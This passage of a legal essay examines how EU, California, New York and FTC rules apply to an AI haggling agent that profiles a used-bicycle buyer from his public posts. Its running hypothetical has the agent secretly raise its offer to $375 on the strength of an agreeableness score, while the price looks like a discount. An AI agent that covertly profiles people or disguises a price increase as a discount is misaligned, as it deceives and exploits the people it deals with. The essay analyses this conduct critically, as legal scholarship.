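In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to both laws in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The AI part left the two manipulation bans, the social scoring ban and the duty to reveal an AI chat partner in place. The GDPR part would make clear that data may be personal for one company but not for another that has no realistic way to identify the person. This wouldn't exempt the bicycle agent's data, because the agent started with the buyer's name. The proposal would also make it easier to justify automated decisions as necessary for a contract, even where a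 human could have made them. The GDPR changes will take effect only if the European Parliament and the member states adopt them.

### California protects inferences but not public posts

Now suppose the sale takes place in Los Angeles. The California Consumer Privacy Act expressly counts inferences as personal information if a business draws them to profile someone's characteristics, such as "psychological trends" or attitudes. In a March 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general concluded that people who ask a business for their data are entitled to see these inferences too, including those the business generated itself.

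The same Act excludes publicly available information, which since January 2023 has included information that a business reasonably believes the consumer has lawfully made available to the general public. The buyer's public posts are therefore probably outside the Act. It is less clear whether an agreeableness score derived from them is too. A company can argue that inferences count only if they come from personal information, which public posts are not. The buyer can reply that he published his thanks to a neighbour but not the score. The attorney general's opinion treated inferences from public sources as covered, which supports the buyer, but it predates the wider exclusion.

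If the Act covers the score, it also limits what the company may use personal information for. The law firm Paul, Weiss points out in *Surveillance Pricing and Algorithmic Pricing* that these uses must match consumers' reasonable expectations, so a business that sets individual prices without disclosing it may be breaking the Act.

None of this applies to the bicycle seller herself, because the Act covers only businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $26 million, handle the data of at least 100,000 people or households, or make at least half of their revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

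### New York's warning label

New York's disclosure law regulates pricing rather than profiling. It took effect on 10 November 2025, according to Data Protection Report's *New York's algorithmic pricing law* (2025). Anyone who sets a price with an algorithm that uses a consumer's personal data must place this notice next to the price: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA".

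The National Retail Federation challenged the law as a violation of free speech. A federal judge rejected the challenge, finding that the notice was reasonably related to a legitimate government interest and not unduly burdensome. The federation's appeal was pending in April 2026, according to *Surveillance Pricing* (2026).

In June 2026, the state legislature passed a bill that would replace the notice with a ban. Regulatory Oversight's *New York Passes One Fair Price Act Banning Surveillance Pricing* (2026) describes the bill's target as the use of data such as browsing history, income or location to charge people different prices for the same product. Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed the bill by 13 November, Smalley (2026) reported in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*. Supporters feared she might weaken it, because New York governors can have bills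 amended as they sign them.

The table compares the current law, *Section 349-A Pricing* (New York State Senate, 2025), with the bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Assembly, 2025).

| | Current law | Bill awaiting signature |
|---|---|---|
| Main rule | Show the notice with the price | Don't use personal data to give customers different prices |
| Who must comply | Companies and natural persons | Companies, natural persons and firms acting for them |
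| What counts as an algorithm | An automated process that uses a set of rules | The same, plus systems whose rules a computer generated |
| Maximum penalty | $1,000 per violation, after a warning letter | $5,000 for the first violation, $20,000 for each later one |
| Exception for negotiated prices | None | None |

Read literally, the current law covers the bicycle sale if it happens in Brooklyn. The seller is a natural person living in New York, a counteroffer is an "offer", and her agent used data about a particular consumer to choose $375. She might argue that a language model doesn't follow "a set of rules" in the ordinary sense. The bill's wider definition would remove that argument.

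Read literally, however, the law would require every haggling agent to show the notice, even one that had never looked at anyone's social media. This is because personal data means any data that someone could reasonably link to a specific consumer, which would include the buyer's own $300 offer. If the notice appeared on every haggled price, buyers couldn't use it to tell which sellers had profiled them. A court might avoid this by limiting the law to data from outside the negotiation, but the text doesn't make that distinction.

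The bill is harder to apply to a private sale. It bans using personal data to set or adjust the "reference price", which it defines as a price openly offered to the public in the regular course of business. A woman selling her only bicycle has no regular course of business. But the bill also bans making any offer that uses surveillance pricing, and it bans collecting data to enable such pricing. Neither ban mentions a reference price. For the bill to apply, there would also have to be different prices for different customers, such as $375 for one buyer and $350 for the next.

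The seller couldn't defend the $375 as a discount from her $400 listing either. The bill allows discounts for groups such as veterans or seniors if the customer volunteers the information, but not if the seller infers it from other data. A buyer could get a lower price by stating that he is 70, but an agent could not give him that discount just because it had worked out his age from a post about a school reunion.

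Both texts protect only people who are buying or renting something. If the bicycle buyer's agent had studied the seller and found that she was moving on Friday, it could have lowered its offer without giving her any notice.

The bill would also give some protection to the company that supplies the agent. A firm acting for a seller would not be liable unless it showed reckless disregard of the seller's prohibited conduct. This makes sense for a payment company that knows nothing about how a shop sets its prices, but less so for a company whose agent looks up the buyer on its own, without the seller's knowledge.

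Other places are moving in the same direction. Smalley reports that on 12 November 2026 New York City's council voted 44 to 5 for a ban, a month after Seattle adopted one. New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland also have restrictions, though these can be narrow. Maryland's law, in force since 1 October 2026, covers food shops of at least 15,000 square feet and food delivery services, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three*.

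### Is a negotiated price a personalized price?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, published a draft policy on personalized pricing on 19 August 2026. Both commissioners voted to seek comments, and the FTC later extended the comment deadline to 25 September. It doesn't appear to have adopted a final version. In October, the FTC (2026) ordered nine companies, including airlines, ride-sharing companies and food-delivery firms, to supply information for a study of personalized pricing.

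The FTC defines personalized pricing as using personal data to set prices based on what a company believes an individual is willing to spend. Sellers who haggle have always tried to guess what the other person will pay, so the definition by itself doesn't distinguish an ordinary bargainer from a profiling agent.

The FTC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) relies on what buyers reasonably expect. According to the draft, shoppers expect a price on a shelf or website to be the same for everyone, so a seller who secretly varies it may be deceiving them. The draft also accepts that individual prices are a long-established norm in some markets, although it gives insurance and credit as examples and does not mention haggling.

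It would be hard to argue that the agent deceived the bicycle buyer merely by giving him an individual price. A buyer who opens with an offer of $300 doesn't expect everyone to pay the same. George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Smalley that shoppers are losing the old advantage of being "essentially anonymous when the price is set", but people who haggle never fully had that advantage.

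The bicycle agent could still mislead the buyer about how it arrived at that price. Under the draft, a seller may be acting deceptively if a customer takes a price for a discount when it is an increase based on his income or habits. The agent's $375 looks like $25 off the listed price, but without the profile the agent would have asked for $350, so the profile raised the offer by $25. The buyer might expect the seller to judge him by his messages, but not by several years of posts.

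To prove deception, the FTC must show that a statement or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and that it is material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choice. A buyer who learned about the profile might well walk away or insist on $350. Unfairness is harder to prove, because it requires a substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits elsewhere don't outweigh. The FTC suggests that a higher personalized price may be a substantial injury, and that consumers can't avoid it if they don't know about it. One buyer's $25 is a weak example of such an injury, though it would be a strong one if the practice were repeated across a million sales.

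The FTC wants sellers to disclose that a price is personalized, on what basis and from what types of data, so a vague notice would not be enough. "A special price for you," for example, would probably mislead people. If the notice said "we estimated your budget from your public posts," buyers would at least know what to object to. The FTC hasn't decided whether a fully disclosed personalized price can still be unfair.

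The draft does not bind the FTC or anyone else, and the FTC would still have to prove a violation of an existing law in every case. It is also written for businesses, and the FTC would be far more likely to pursue a company whose agent profiles buyers by default than a woman selling one bicycle.

### May the agent collect the posts at all?

American courts have mostly allowed companies to collect public web pages automatically, as long as they don't break a contract. The leading case involved hiQ Labs, which was in much the same business as a profiling agent. It collected public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions of which employees might quit. LinkedIn ordered it to stop, relying partly on a federal law against unauthorized access to computers. In April 2022, a federal appeals court held that this law probably doesn't apply to pages that anyone can open without a password.

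hiQ lost anyway. In November 2022, a lower court found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended the next month with a $500,000 judgment against it.

A website's contract may not apply to someone who collects data without logging in. In January 2024, a California judge ruled against Meta in its case against Bright Data, a company that collects web data for others. Meta's terms restricted what people did as users of Facebook and Instagram, and Meta had not shown that Bright Data collected anything while logged in. The bicycle seller is in a worse position because she has an account, her agent may need it to see the buyer's page, and Facebook's terms forbid automated collection without Meta's permission.

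Such terms protect the platform more than the buyer. Meta can give its own agent the permission it refuses to others, and the buyer has no say. In Europe, the GDPR applies whatever the platform allows. In a joint statement in August 2023, data protection authorities from several countries said that publicly accessible personal information is still subject to privacy law in most places.

### Should there be a right to reasonable inferences?

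None of these rules directly requires an inference about someone to be sound. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt criticized EU law for this in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), arguing that the GDPR protects the data people provide much better than the conclusions companies draw from that data. A person can correct a wrong date of birth, but it is hard to correct a prediction or an opinion. They also read *YS* and *Nowak* as signs that the Court doesn't think data protection law is meant for judging whether an assessment is sound.

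They proposed that companies should have to justify high-risk inferences before using them. They considered an inference high-risk if it is hard to verify, is used for important decisions, and either invades privacy or can damage a reputation. The company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. People could then challenge an inference that fails these tests.

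The bicycle profile would be hard to justify under the new right. Thank-you notes are a strange basis for setting a price, agreeableness is barely relevant to what someone will pay, and the estimate of agreeableness is unreliable. But the right covers only important decisions, and the seller could argue that the price of a used bicycle isn't one. The right would do more to protect a tenant or a job applicant.

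Other lawyers think existing law covers bad inferences. In *Opinions can be incorrect (in our opinion)!* (2020), Dara Hallinan and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that the GDPR's accuracy principle applies to opinions as well as facts. An opinion can be inaccurate if it rests on wrong or incomplete facts, or on an unreliable method. The GDPR also requires controllers to process data fairly and to demonstrate that they comply. On this reading, a company that profiles buyers already has to show that its method works.

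This reading is persuasive, and the Court's more recent rulings on credit scores suggest that it is willing to look at how companies produce their predictions. The main practical difference is that Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal would require the company to justify its method before it scored anyone. Under the accuracy principle, the buyer would usually have to discover the profile and complain, or a regulator would have to investigate. The buyer is unlikely to discover the profile or complain, because he thinks he got a $25 discount on the bicycle.
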